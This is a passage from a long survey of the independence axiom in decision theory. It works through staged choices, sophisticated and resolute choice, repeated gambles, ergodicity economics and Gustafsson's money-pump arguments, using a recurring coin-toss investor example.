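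In a 1956 paper about people whose tastes change, the economist Robert Strotz had doubted that anyone could keep to such a plan without a device to bind her. The investor could give a friend written instructions to take the gamble, but Etchart-Vincent observes that such devices change the decision tree. The investor no longer has a choice after tails, so her success doesn't show that keeping to a plan unaided is possible or rational.

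### Sophisticated choice: giving up the best plan

Strotz recommended what economists now call *sophisticated choice*. The person predicts what she will do at each later point, rules out every plan she would not carry out, and picks the best of the rest. The investor predicts that she will take the £30 after tails, so she rules out the plan to gamble and settles for £47.50. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra applied this approach to people who violate independence.

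Lotito says that the investor is dynamically consistent because she does what she planned. Etchart-Vincent disagrees, because the investor's plan was not the one she judged best, and credits her only with the weaker property of *behavioural consistency*. On the definition used here, Etchart-Vincent is right. The investor correctly predicts what she will do, but before the toss she would pay up to £8.75 to have her later choice taken away.

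A potential addict who refuses a first dose for the same reason seems wise, because he is protecting himself against a drug that would change his tastes. This defence is not available to the investor, whose formula for valuing lotteries stays the same throughout. Some economists describe sophisticated choice as a game between several selves of one person, which makes the loss look like a failure to cooperate. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that this description is unnecessary, at least for choices that violate Savage's sure-thing principle. He derives the same behaviour from assumptions about a single person's preferences between decision trees. A person with one coherent set of preferences can therefore accept the loss knowingly, but the loss remains.

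### Segal: counting the stages

In 1990 the economist Uzi Segal developed the third reply, which is to give up reduction. The person values a staged lottery by working backwards, replacing each later lottery with the sum of money she considers equally good. She then values the first stage as a lottery with those sums as prizes.

If the investor does this, the gamble after tails counts as £25. The plan to gamble becomes an even chance of £100 or £25, which she values at £43.75. The plan to take the £30 is still worth £47.50, so she prefers it before the toss as well as after it. She keeps to her best plan and ignores the lost chance of £100, so she satisfies dynamic consistency and separability. When lotteries come in stages, she also satisfies independence, because replacing a later lottery with a better one always improves the whole lottery.

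But she would value the gambling plan at £56.25 if a single draw decided everything, so she would pay up to £12.50 to have one draw instead of two, with the same chances of the same prizes. Someone who hates suspense could have a reason to do this, but the investor as first described could not, so Segal's reply saves her formula for single draws by changing what she cares about.

Etchart-Vincent thinks this reply avoids the usual charges of irrationality, and notes that people often violate reduction in experiments. She thinks it is not popular because the calculations are difficult. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a stage. If a machine draws two random numbers a microsecond apart, it is hard to see why that should cost the investor £12.50.

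Economists face a related trade-off when they model saving and investment. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) list three desirable properties of preferences: consistency over time, separate attitudes to time and to risk, and indifference to when a risk resolves. Standard models cannot have all three.

### A weaker separability

Gul and Lantto kept reduction and dynamic consistency but weakened separability. Suppose that one of a person's best plans leads to lottery A. Later she reaches a choice that includes A, and every other option there was also available at the start. Under their weaker principle, A must still be acceptable. The risk she has run has neither improved nor worsened her options, so she cannot justify changing her mind by citing elation or disappointment.

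The investor violates even this, because she likes £25 and the gamble equally but would pay to avoid a coin toss between them. Suppose she can either take the gamble now or toss a coin. Heads gives her £25, and tails lets her choose between £25 and the gamble. Her two best plans are taking the gamble now and tossing the coin with the plan to choose £25 on tails. Her worst plan is to toss the coin and choose the gamble on tails.

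The gamble was among the best results she could get at the start, and it is still available after tails. But she has to turn it down, because if she takes it, she will have followed the worst of the three plans.

Gul and Lantto prove that the weaker principle is equivalent to betweenness for dynamically consistent people whose preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance. They prove the same of a condition about planning each branch separately. Suppose a commuter finds two plans equally good and better than any others: to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Under this condition, driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should be just as good. If it isn't, she can't decide what to do if it rains without first deciding what to do if it is sunny.

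Betweenness allows Allais's choices, so the weaker premises do not imply independence. They do favour Williamson and Bottomley's weighted-linear utility over Buchak's theory, which generally violates betweenness. The investor can answer as before that a risk she ran still counts, but that answer is least convincing here, where the risk left her with nothing better or worse to choose from. Gul and Lantto acknowledge that Machina's parent violates even the weaker principle. They attribute this to concern for fairness when a prize cannot be divided, and think it may matter less for a theory of choice under risk.

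### Departing from expected utility at one stage

*Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) keeps separability in full, along with dynamic consistency, but applies both only to the decision tree a person actually faces. In its example, a firm chooses a product, learns what it costs to make, and then chooses how to market it without knowing the size of the market. The firm may plan by working backwards through this tree without committing to value its plans the same way if it learned the size of the market first.

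They add a condition called *sequential consistency*. If a person uses one family of theories, such as the rank-dependent family, at every stage, her resulting valuation of complete plans must also belong to that family. Someone who finds the axioms of rank-dependence convincing would not want to violate them merely by working backwards. The condition affects different theories very differently.

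| Family of theories | Where a person may depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rank-dependent | Only in the last stage |
| Betweenness | Only in the first stage |
| Weighted-linear utility | Nowhere |
| Multiple priors | At every stage |

The reason is easiest to see in rank-dependent theories, where the weight of a result depends on its rank among all the results of a plan. If a result in the high-cost branch improves, it may overtake results in the low-cost branch and change their weights. But a person who works backwards values each branch separately. Working backwards agrees with valuing the plan as a whole only if results in one branch never affect the weights in the other, which requires her to weight the branches themselves by ordinary probabilities.

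This seriously restricts Buchak's theory, because a person must then know which stage is the last. Thoma and Weisberg had objected that even a prize of $1 million is a gamble over the lives it may lead to. If they are right, few stages outside a thought experiment are the last. Weighted-linear utility, which passes Gul and Lantto's test, is restricted even more, because someone who accepts Sarin and Wakker's conditions can use it only in the special case where it reduces to expected utility.

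The multiple-priors theory does best, but it does not account for Allais's choices. In this theory, a person who does not know the probabilities considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility, which can explain Ellsberg's choices. When the probabilities are known, as in Allais's problem, she has only one distribution to consider, so she maximises expected utility.

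Sarin and Wakker allow that readers who dislike the restrictions their condition places on rank-dependent and betweenness theories can treat it as an argument for expected utility. But the condition restricts only people committed to a particular theory. It adds nothing for someone who claims only that her ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and always favours more money. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the investor if she has no general theory, but it does apply to people who defend one as a norm.

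### Seidenfeld: independence or completeness

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked in 1988 whether it is worse to give up independence or to give up a complete ranking. His test was to replace an option at the end of a decision tree with another that the person would find exactly as good if she got there, and see whether this changes how she values the whole tree.

It does for the investor. Suppose a coin toss pays her £100 on heads and gives her the gamble on tails, with no choice to make. She values this arrangement at £56.25. She is indifferent between the gamble alone and £25, but replacing the gamble with £25 lowers the arrangement's value to her to £43.75.

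Someone with incomplete preferences can pass the test if she keeps independence. Suppose she has several utility functions and is indifferent between two lotteries only if they have the same expected utility under every one. Replacing one lottery with the other then leaves the whole tree's expected utility unchanged under each function. Seidenfeld concluded that giving up independence causes a kind of incoherence in staged choices that giving up completeness does not.

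But the test assumes separability. After tails, Machina's investor would value the gamble at £41.67, so she would not be indifferent between it and £25. Replacing the gamble with £41.67 leaves the value of the whole prospect at £56.25. Seidenfeld's comparison therefore counts against sophisticated choosers but not against Machina. Gaps in preference also cause problems in staged choices, as they did for Lederman's consumer.

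### Refusing free information

Someone who maximises expected utility never expects to be worse off for getting free information before she chooses, because she can ignore it. Wakker showed in 1988 that this can fail for people who violate independence, and Edward Schlee and Ronald Hilton published related results in 1990.

Suppose the investor must choose whether to take the £30 or the gamble if the coin lands tails. She can decide now, or hear the result first at no cost. If she decides now, she picks the gamble, and her prospects are worth £56.25. If she waits and hears "tails", she will take the £30, so waiting is worth only £47.50. She will therefore refuse the news, and would pay up to £8.75 not to hear it. Anyone who prefers A to B but BpC to ApC will likewise avoid free information, if she accepts reduction and separability and can predict her own choices.

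How a person responds depends on which premise she gives up.

- A sophisticated chooser refuses the news only while she can still change her choice. Once she has committed herself to the gamble, hearing the result does her no harm.
- A *myopic* chooser, who does not foresee her change of mind, accepts the news and ends up with the plan she ranked lower.
- Machina's chooser and McClennen's are unaffected, since they take the gamble after tails anyway.
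- Segal's chooser refuses the news even after committing herself, because it splits one draw into two. With the gamble already chosen, hearing the coin first lowers the value of her prospects from £56.25 to £43.75.

Refusing information can be reasonable. People avoid hearing how a film ends because they want to enjoy the surprise, and someone on a diet may prefer not to know what is in the fridge because he expects to be tempted into something he will regret. The investor, by contrast, expects only to make the choice that is best by her own formula at that moment. So her refusal is reasonable given what she will do later, but it shows that her earlier and later preferences conflict.

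The economist Brian Hill disputes the general conclusion for choices without known probabilities. Hill (2020) argues that economists have stated dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better statement removes its conflict with rivals of expected utility. An earlier version, *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill 2013), holds that under these rival theories free information is never harmful unless it compromises other information the person was expecting. If so, some people who seem to refuse information are objecting to exchanging one kind of information for another. That would help people who choose as Ellsberg described, but it less clearly helps the investor, who knows every probability and objects to the news because of what she will then do.

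### Which premise people give up

In their 1979 work on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky put Allais's simpler problem in stages. Subjects imagined a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. If the game continued, they would get either 3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and they had to choose between these before it began. Of 141 people, 78 per cent chose the sure 3,000. Over the whole game, the options amount to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. When another 95 people saw them described that way, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. Among people who faced the second stage on its own, 80 per cent chose the sure 3,000, nearly the same share as in the staged game.

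These subjects seem to have ignored the first stage, as Segal's chooser would, and so violated reduction. Sarin and Wakker cite the experiment as part of the evidence that people work backwards. However, the choices were hypothetical, and some subjects may simply not have multiplied the probabilities.

Etchart-Vincent reports that experiments on staged choices were still scarce in 2002, partly because they are hard to design and interpret. In 1998, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran one of the first with real payments, giving each subject a single problem. Subjects who had to commit themselves before the first stage chose differently from those who chose after surviving it. This is a failure of dynamic consistency, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects had violated reduction.

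In 2020 Han Bleichrodt and his co-authors tested separability against dynamic consistency with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Each subject chose between bets before and after receiving a signal about the ball. Most subjects who showed no aversion to unknown odds satisfied both principles, as expected utility theory predicts. Most who avoided unknown odds satisfied separability but violated dynamic consistency.

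The urn experiment involves unknown odds, so it is only indirect evidence about people who choose as Allais did. Still, none of the three experiments suggests that people usually respond as Machina or McClennen recommend, by basing their current choice on a lost chance or an earlier plan. That does not make those responses irrational, but defenders of Allais's choices can hardly claim that ordinary people had them in mind all along.

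## From 2009: whether repeated gambles bring the axiom back

In 1963 Samuelson described a lunch with a colleague who refused a bet with even chances of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019) recounts in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that Samuelson showed this violates expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever he has after 99 bets, he would refuse the hundredth, so independence implies that he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 bets to 99, and so on down to no bets, so he should refuse the whole series.

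Yet the colleague seems sensible. A hundred bets pay $5,000 on average, with a chance of less than 1 in 2,000 of losing money. The investor who values a lottery at the average of the lower result in two independent plays agrees with him, because one bet is worth minus $25 to her and a hundred are worth about $4,155. She violates independence, but when she faces enough bets together, she judges them almost entirely by their average. Armstrong (2009) argued in the LessWrong post *Expected utility without the independence axiom* that this happens to nearly everyone who drops the axiom.

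### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that the person never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain. The second is that she values a gamble at almost its average if its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is small enough compared with that average. Both conditions measure results in utility, so the argument assumes she already has a utility function. The investor meets both conditions, with utility equal to money.

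Suppose she will be offered n independent bets, each with a positive average β and a standard deviation of at most K. The total has an average of nβ, but its standard deviation is at most K√n, because independent gains and losses partly cancel out. As n grows, the spread shrinks relative to the average, so for any small fraction ε, she values the whole set at more than (1 − ε)nβ once n is large enough. If she refused more than a fraction ε of the bets, the total from the rest would average less than (1 − ε)nβ, so she would value them at less than that. She must therefore accept nearly all the bets. The table shows this for the colleague's bet.

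| Number of bets | Average total | Standard deviation | Spread relative to average | Investor's value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 300% | −$25 |
| 3 | $150 | $260 | 173% | $3.13 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 30% | $41.55 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | 3% | $49.15 |

Armstrong concludes that "expected utility sneaks in via aggregation", but this does not restore the axiom. Independence is about mixing gambles, so that a person gets either A or C, while Armstrong adds them, so that she gets both. The investor meets his two conditions and still makes Allais's choices when she faces them once. A reader of the post also noted that the conditions do not seem to rule those choices out. Someone who drops the axiom also cannot get her utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and needs another source for them, perhaps the strength of her desires, which Allais used.

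The bets must also be independent. If a single coin decided all hundred, the investor would win $20,000 or lose $10,000. The spread would still be 300 per cent of the average, and she would pay up to $2,500 to avoid the bets. Many real risks are partly linked in this way. For example, shares can all fall in the same crash.

### One gamble at a time, or a whole life

The colleague's caution is a problem for expected utility theory, which can explain it only by the falling value of extra money. Thoma calculates that if the colleague refuses the bet at every relevant level of wealth, an extra dollar when he is $2,000 richer is worth at most 0.2 per cent of what a dollar is worth to him now. Hardly anyone's desire for money falls that fast. Buchak's theory, of which the investor's rule is a special case, seems to do better because it allows him to refuse one bet and accept a hundred.

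Thoma argues that this advantage disappears because people face risky choices all their lives. Suppose someone can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be late or early. If the stakes are like those of the colleague's bet, then under the investor's rule she should cycle when she considers two journeys together, but take the train when she considers three. It is hard to see why the better way to work should depend on how many journeys she considers at once. Thoma therefore applies a principle from Joyce: a decision about part of one's life is rational only if one has reason to expect that one would decide the same way after considering everything relevant. If a person also keeps to her plans, as McClennen's resolute chooser does, she should judge small gambles as parts of one lifelong gamble, and she will then treat them almost as an expected utility maximiser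 would.

A few gambles may be enough. If the investor already holds one bet like the colleague's, a second raises the value of her position from minus $25 to minus $12.50, so she should accept it. Thoma suspects that the colleague was already taking worse gambles every day by keeping retirement savings in shares.

A defender of Buchak's theory can say that people may consider their choices singly or together, as they like. But then the investor could accept every bet, refuse every bet or take only some, all with the same attitude to risk. Thoma objects that the theory would give the investor little guidance, and that the investor's risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude.

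Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the agreement with simple averages has large exceptions. If two options have the same average, such as curing one person of blindness for certain and an even chance of curing two or none, a cautious person can prefer the safe one however often she faces the choice. The agreement can also come very slowly. Wilkinson compares curing one person for certain with a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. By the investor's rule, the gamble becomes better only after more than 300,000 repetitions. (Wilkinson puts the number at 11, but 11 gambles have only about a 10 per cent chance of curing anyone.)

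The drift towards averages also happens to people who obey independence. According to Wilkinson, someone who maximises the expected square root of the number of people cured prefers the certain cure until she faces the choice more than 2,540 times. So the drift cannot be evidence for the axiom, because it brings a person closer to ignoring risk, which independence does not require.

Wilkinson's most important exception is a rare decision with very high stakes, such as Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons. Small gambles elsewhere in life barely dilute a risk that large. Allais's million-dollar problem is a less secure example. Suppose the investor applies her rule with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and the other risks in her life follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is a tenth of the utility of $1 million, she gives up the sure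 million for the three-way gamble. Uncertainty about a career could easily be that large, so someone who takes the lifelong view may make Allais's choices only when the prizes are much bigger than her other risks.

She probably does not have to take this view. If she learns the result of each bet before the next, the lifelong view requires her to keep counting bets that are already settled. Whether she should do so is the same question as whether the investor should still count £100 she can no longer win. Someone who accepts decision-tree separability will count only what lies ahead, so she will become more cautious near the end of a series of bets, or of her life. If she knows which of the colleague's hundred bets is the last, she will refuse it, and by working backwards she will refuse them all, giving up a plan she valued at $4,155. Sophisticated choosers already suffer this kind of loss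 in Hammond's trees. Repetition makes the loss larger but provides no new reason to accept separability.

### Gains that multiply

Armstrong's bets add to or subtract from a total, but many investments multiply it. Suppose a fair coin multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds she typically loses about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). The table shows what happens if she starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds.

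| Share of wealth at risk each round | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 |
| None | $100 | $100 |

If she risks everything, a few extremely lucky sequences produce the high average, and her chance of finishing ahead is only about 14 per cent. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation is more than 4,000 times the average, so the spread grows relative to the average instead of shrinking. *On The Independence Axiom* correctly objects that Armstrong's reasoning about sums does not cover such cases.

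*Ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, starts from this gap. A quantity is ergodic here if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible outcomes, which is not true of wealth in the coin game. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) proposed that people should maximise growth over time, and claimed that this resolves the fundamental problem of decision theory.

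Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, explain how to calculate the growth rate. They look for a function of wealth whose average change per round equals its long-run rate of change. This function is wealth itself when gains add up and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. In the coin game, the average change in log wealth is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so a person who maximises growth refuses to risk everything. If she can choose how much to risk, she risks a quarter of her wealth.

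An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth does exactly the same, and she satisfies independence, as every expected utility maximiser does. Scott Garrabrant, who wants to drop the axiom for other reasons, agrees that betting to maximise log wealth fits expected utility. Armstrong's argument works again here, because multiplying wealth adds to its logarithm. The coin game is therefore a reason not to maximise average money, but expected utility theory never required anyone to maximise it. *Ergodicity in Economics*, a note on Peters's work, also rejects the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity.

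Rationality doesn't require everyone to maximise growth either. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories in a standard investment problem. If a risky fund returns 3 percentage points a year more than a safe one and has a volatility of 20 per cent, the growth rule invests 75 per cent of a person's wealth in it. Under a common family of utility functions, the share is 75 per cent divided by a measure of the person's caution, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Someone with a caution of 2 invests 37.5 per cent. She will almost certainly end up poorer than the growth maximiser if both wait long enough, but she may care more about possible bad results before then. Conversely, a reader of *On The Independence Axiom* pointed out that someone who has one dollar, needs two and has no other way to get them has good reason to play the coin game.

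### Does maximising growth break the axiom?

*On The Independence Axiom* nevertheless presents ergodicity economics as a principled way to violate independence. It argues that the right decision rule depends on the whole process, so a person should judge by log wealth if the common component C makes wealth multiply, and by wealth itself if C makes wealth grow by addition. Her preference between A and B can therefore reverse when C changes.

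One critic in the comments answered that her policy changes but her preferences over final results do not. Someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000 values the colleague's bet at $48.88, almost its average of $50, because the logarithm is nearly straight over such a small range. So she behaves almost as the additive rule recommends without changing her utility function. The essay's author correctly replied that the additive rule ignores risk completely, not just approximately, and that the two rules disagree about large bets. With only $150, for example, the person with logarithmic utility refuses the bet and the additive rule accepts it. But the critic had a good answer, that ignoring risk when a bet could cost most of one's wealth is a poor way to make wealth grow.

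The disagreement about large bets does not by itself show a violation of independence. To someone with $100, "multiply by 1.5 or 0.6" and "gain $50 or lose $40" are the same lottery if she plays once. If she plays a hundred times, they lead to very different lotteries over final wealth, so she can accept one and refuse the other without violating independence. If she will play only once and still treats them differently, she is responding to how the bet is described. The author says her preferences concern the process as well as the final wealth. But then the process is part of the outcome, so changing it changes the outcomes being compared.

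The author also describes the growth maximiser as a resolute chooser. Another reader objected that anyone who is dynamically consistent keeps to her plan, including expected utility maximisers. Showing that growth requires giving up separability would take a case where reconsidering leads the growth maximiser away from her plan. The coin game is not such a case, because risking a quarter is still best after every round.

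Other critics say that the theory violates completeness instead, because no single function makes both additive and multiplicative processes ergodic. The author responds by using a different function for each, which gives one growth rate in dollars and another in per cent. Peters and Adamou's underlying criterion can still compare the two processes, because it favours the one that almost certainly makes a person richer given enough time. For example, steady growth of 1 per cent eventually overtakes any fixed yearly sum.

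The objection is stronger for mixtures, which are the subject of the independence axiom. Suppose fund A grows at 5 per cent a year, B at 1 per cent and C at 3 per cent. The criterion prefers A to B. Now let one coin toss decide whether a person gets C or the other fund for good. The mix of A and C is not almost certain to make her richer than the mix of B and C, because half the time she gets C either way. The criterion therefore gives no preference between the mixes, although independence requires one. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring the long-run growth rate to be the same however chance events turn out.

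If we apply the criterion to these mixtures anyway, it does violate independence, as the essay's author says. But it does so because it doesn't rank the mix with A higher, even though that mix is never worse and may be better. The natural repair is to average the growth rates over the coin toss, which gives 4 per cent against 2 per cent. The repaired rule satisfies independence for such mixtures.

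Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) gives axioms for maximising growth that include completeness and a condition called independence. The condition requires anyone who prefers asset A to asset B to prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. But Lawson's mixtures are portfolios that hold some of each asset, not coin tosses between them. This makes the condition harder to accept than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because C may protect its owner against losses on B but not on A. B and C are then complements, like Samuelson's left and right shoes.

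Repetition changes which lotteries a person faces, but the independence axiom restricts how she ranks any lotteries she might face. If she faces many small, independent gambles whose gains add up, repetition can justify ranking them by their average payoff. If her gains multiply and she wants long-run growth, it can justify ranking gambles by expected log wealth. But repetition gives her no reason to rank a single large lottery as the axiom requires, and the goal of long-run growth gives someone who already obeys the axiom no reason to stop.

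## From 2020: money-pump arguments with weaker premises

A defender of the axiom who cannot appeal to repetition must rely on choices made in stages. Hammond's theorem about such choices assumed a rule for every finite decision tree, and many people find that assumption too strong. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020), Gustafsson asked how little one has to assume, which depends on the version of the axiom one wants to defend. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson turned the arguments into money pumps, in which a person knows all the offers in advance and still pays for something she could have kept for free.

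### Four versions of the axiom

Each version applies to all lotteries A, B, C and D and every probability p above 0 and below 1.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | If she prefers A to B, she does not prefer BpC to ApC |
| Strong | If she prefers A to B, she prefers ApC to BpC |
| Biconditional | She finds A at least as good as B if and only if she finds ApC at least as good as BpC |
| Constant outcomes | If she prefers ApC to BpC, she does not prefer BpD to ApD |

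The weak version forbids only that someone who prefers A to B prefer the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. The strong version also forbids them from being indifferent between the mixtures or having no view about how they compare. For someone with complete preferences, the biconditional version is equivalent to the usual form of the axiom.

Allais's choices violate the constant-outcomes version. Let A be $1 million and B be a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Someone who makes these choices prefers the mixture with A when the constant outcome is $1 million (problem 1) and the mixture with B when it is nothing (problem 2). These choices alone do not violate the weak version, because Allais did not ask whether people prefer A or B on its own. But if this person prefers A, her choice in problem 2 reverses that preference, and if she prefers B, her choice in problem 1 does. She therefore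 violates the weak version unless she is exactly indifferent between A and B or cannot compare them.

Buchak's chooser is not in that position. She squares probabilities, and she makes Allais's choices when the three sums have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Mixing either A or B with an 89 per cent chance of nothing multiplies its value by 0.11², so it doesn't change which of them she prefers. She takes the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in problem 2, so she must prefer B to A. Her choice of the sure million in problem 1 therefore violates the weak version.

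### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The pump for the weak version works on any reversal, and the investor's usual example shows how. She holds a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads and an even chance of £100 or nothing if it lands tails. The ticket is worth £56.25 to her. She knows that she will face two offers:

1. Before the toss, she can pay £5 to keep the ticket and receive no further offers.
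2. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, she can exchange the gamble for £30.

After tails she would take the £30, because the gamble alone is worth only £25 to her. She foresees this, so refusing the first offer gives her an even chance of £100 or £30, which she values at £47.50. Paying leaves her with her ticket less £5, which she values at £51.25, so she pays. Yet if she had refused both offers, she would have kept the same ticket and been £5 richer however the coin landed. Any fee below £8.75 would work, and the exploiter never has to make the second offer.

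In general, suppose someone prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. She starts with BpC and can exchange it for a version that adds a small loss to every result. If she refuses and then gets B, she can exchange it for A. She foresees that she would, so she accepts the loss. Hammond had published a similar decision tree in 1988, in a comment on Seidenfeld.

A sophisticated chooser pays in this pump because she looks ahead. Someone who never looked ahead would refuse to give £5 for a ticket she already had, and would then take the £30 after tails. She would end up with the plan she ranked lower, but she would pay nobody. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never abandon a plan. That holds for the older kind of pump the essay describes, in which a person pays to adopt a plan before a coin lands and pays again to abandon it afterwards,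 but not for this one.

Arguments that work backwards through a tree often rely on the assumption that a person would trust her own rationality even after making a mistake. Gustafsson avoids this assumption by building money pumps in which the recommended choice comes first and ends the series. If it were rational for the investor to refuse the first offer, she would still be rational after tails and could count on this, so she would expect to take the £30. But refusing would then be worse than paying, so refusing cannot be rational.

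Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational for someone with the investor's preferences, since she cannot make her later self keep the gamble. But he argues that the preferences themselves are irrational, because they prevent her from carrying out the better plan.

### A pump for Allais's choices

The pump for the constant-outcomes version uses both of Allais's problems. On the toss of a fair coin, heads gives a person the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and tails gives her the three-way gamble. Someone with Allais's preferences rejects each of these lotteries in favour of the other option in its problem. After the toss, she may pay $2 to switch to that other option. Before the toss, she may pay $1 to have no such offer later.

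She would pay $2 after heads for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and $2 after tails for the sure million. The table shows her overall chances before the toss.

| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 5% | 50% | 45% | $0 |
| Pay before the toss | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
| Exchange after the toss | 5% | 50% | 45% | $2 |

The exchanges cost $2 and leave her overall chances unchanged. She foresees that she will make them, so she pays $1 to prevent them, though she could have had the same chances for nothing. The pump adapts Raiffa's urn argument, but in Raiffa's examples the person did not suffer a sure loss.

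The agent needs only a very weak form of stochastic dominance to prefer losing $1 to losing $2 with the same chances. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger form, so a critic can hardly object to this premise.

The same pump works against Ellsberg's choices. Suppose she gets the bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, she would pay to exchange the first bet for one on "black or yellow", or the second for one on red. With or without these exchanges, every ball wins on exactly one side of the coin. Her chance of winning $100 is therefore one half whatever the unknown proportion of black balls, so the exchanges again gain her nothing.

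### What each version requires

The pumps in the book share six premises:

- *Separability*: what is rational at a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it.
- *Foresight*: a person predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least as long as she has made no irrational choice.
- *Unexploitability*: someone who knows all the offers does not pay for what she would have kept by refusing them all.
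- *A margin of preference*: if she prefers X to Y, there is some small loss she would accept and still prefer X.
- *Invulnerability*: if certain preferences force a person to violate a requirement of reason in some possible situation, they are irrational even if the situation never arises.
- *Possibility*: someone could face the offers in question.

The stronger versions need additional premises. The 2020 paper uses a shorter list, because its arguments do not involve payments.

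| Version | Additional premises in the book | All premises in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Guidance, invulnerability |
| Constant outcomes | Weak dominance | Guidance, invulnerability, margin of preference, weak dominance |
| Strong | Completeness, transitivity, stronger dominance | Guidance, invulnerability, margin of preference, completeness, transitivity, stronger dominance |
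| Biconditional | The same as for the strong version, and that a slightly worse copy of a lottery is always worse | The same as for the strong version |

"Guidance" is the principle that a person does not follow a plan if, at any point she reaches, she prefers what another available plan would give her. The investor in Hammond's tree must violate it, because before the toss it forbids the plan to take the £30, and after tails it forbids the plan to gamble. Gustafsson therefore derives the weak version from guidance and invulnerability alone, and calls these assumptions very minimal.

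The list is short partly because guidance combines two of Hammond's premises. It requires a person to follow the plan she prefers at every point, which covers dynamic consistency. It also assumes separability, meaning that after tails she still ranks the £30 above the gamble, as she would if there had been no coin. Machina's investor, who prefers the gamble after tails, can satisfy guidance.

Both works also assume reduction, since they define a lottery as a probability distribution over final outcomes. Segal's chooser values a staged lottery by working backwards, so before the toss she already prefers the plan to take the £30 and has no reason to pay the £5.

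The investor would have a weak defence if she rejected invulnerability on the grounds that nobody will ever make her these offers, since contradictory beliefs are a fault even in someone whom nobody questions. A better objection is that the premise would also make it irrational always to prefer more money. Suppose someone can take more money at each of infinitely many steps, but has to return it all and pay a fee if she never stops. If she always prefers more money, she might seem bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that if rationality required her to accept them all, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. She will still miss out on some money wherever she stops, so the premise of a money-pump argument has to be that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept, not that it is irrational to miss a gain.

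### Why the weak version is not enough

Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, the strong version gives expected utility theory, but the weak version does not. Gustafsson proves this with an invented theory called Cancelling Utility Theory, which divides final outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A chance of a cancelling outcome only offsets an equal chance of a good one, so a cancelling outcome is not bad in itself.

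| Lottery | Chance of good | Chance of cancelling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Neutral outcome | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Even mix of good and cancelling | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Even mix of neutral and cancelling | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Someone who follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent when each is mixed evenly with an outcome that cancels the good one. That violates the strong version, so she does not maximise expected utility. But mixing never reverses her preferences, because the difference between the two chances is linear in the probabilities, and raising negative values to zero can turn a preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. She therefore satisfies the weak version and, for the same reason, the constant-outcomes version. Her ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous.

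The theory is hard to recommend, and an obvious objection is that, under it, replacing a neutral outcome with a good one in half of the cases is no improvement. This violates dominance, one of the premises Gustafsson adds to reach the strong version. Suppose someone prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC.

1. Some slightly worse version of A, call it A⁻, is still better than B to her, because she prefers A by a margin.
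2. By dominance, she prefers ApC to A⁻pC.
3. She is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by transitivity she prefers BpC to A⁻pC.
4. She now prefers A⁻ to B but BpC to A⁻pC, which is a reversal, so the pump for the weak version works on her.

The investor's preferences are an example. She prefers £41.67 to an even chance of £100 or nothing, but is indifferent between them when each is mixed evenly with £100. If we reduce the £41.67 to £40, she still prefers the sure sum to the gamble, but now prefers the gamble's mixture, which she values at £56.25, to the sure sum's, which she values at £55. A similar argument covers the remaining cases that the biconditional version forbids.

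### The gap left by completeness

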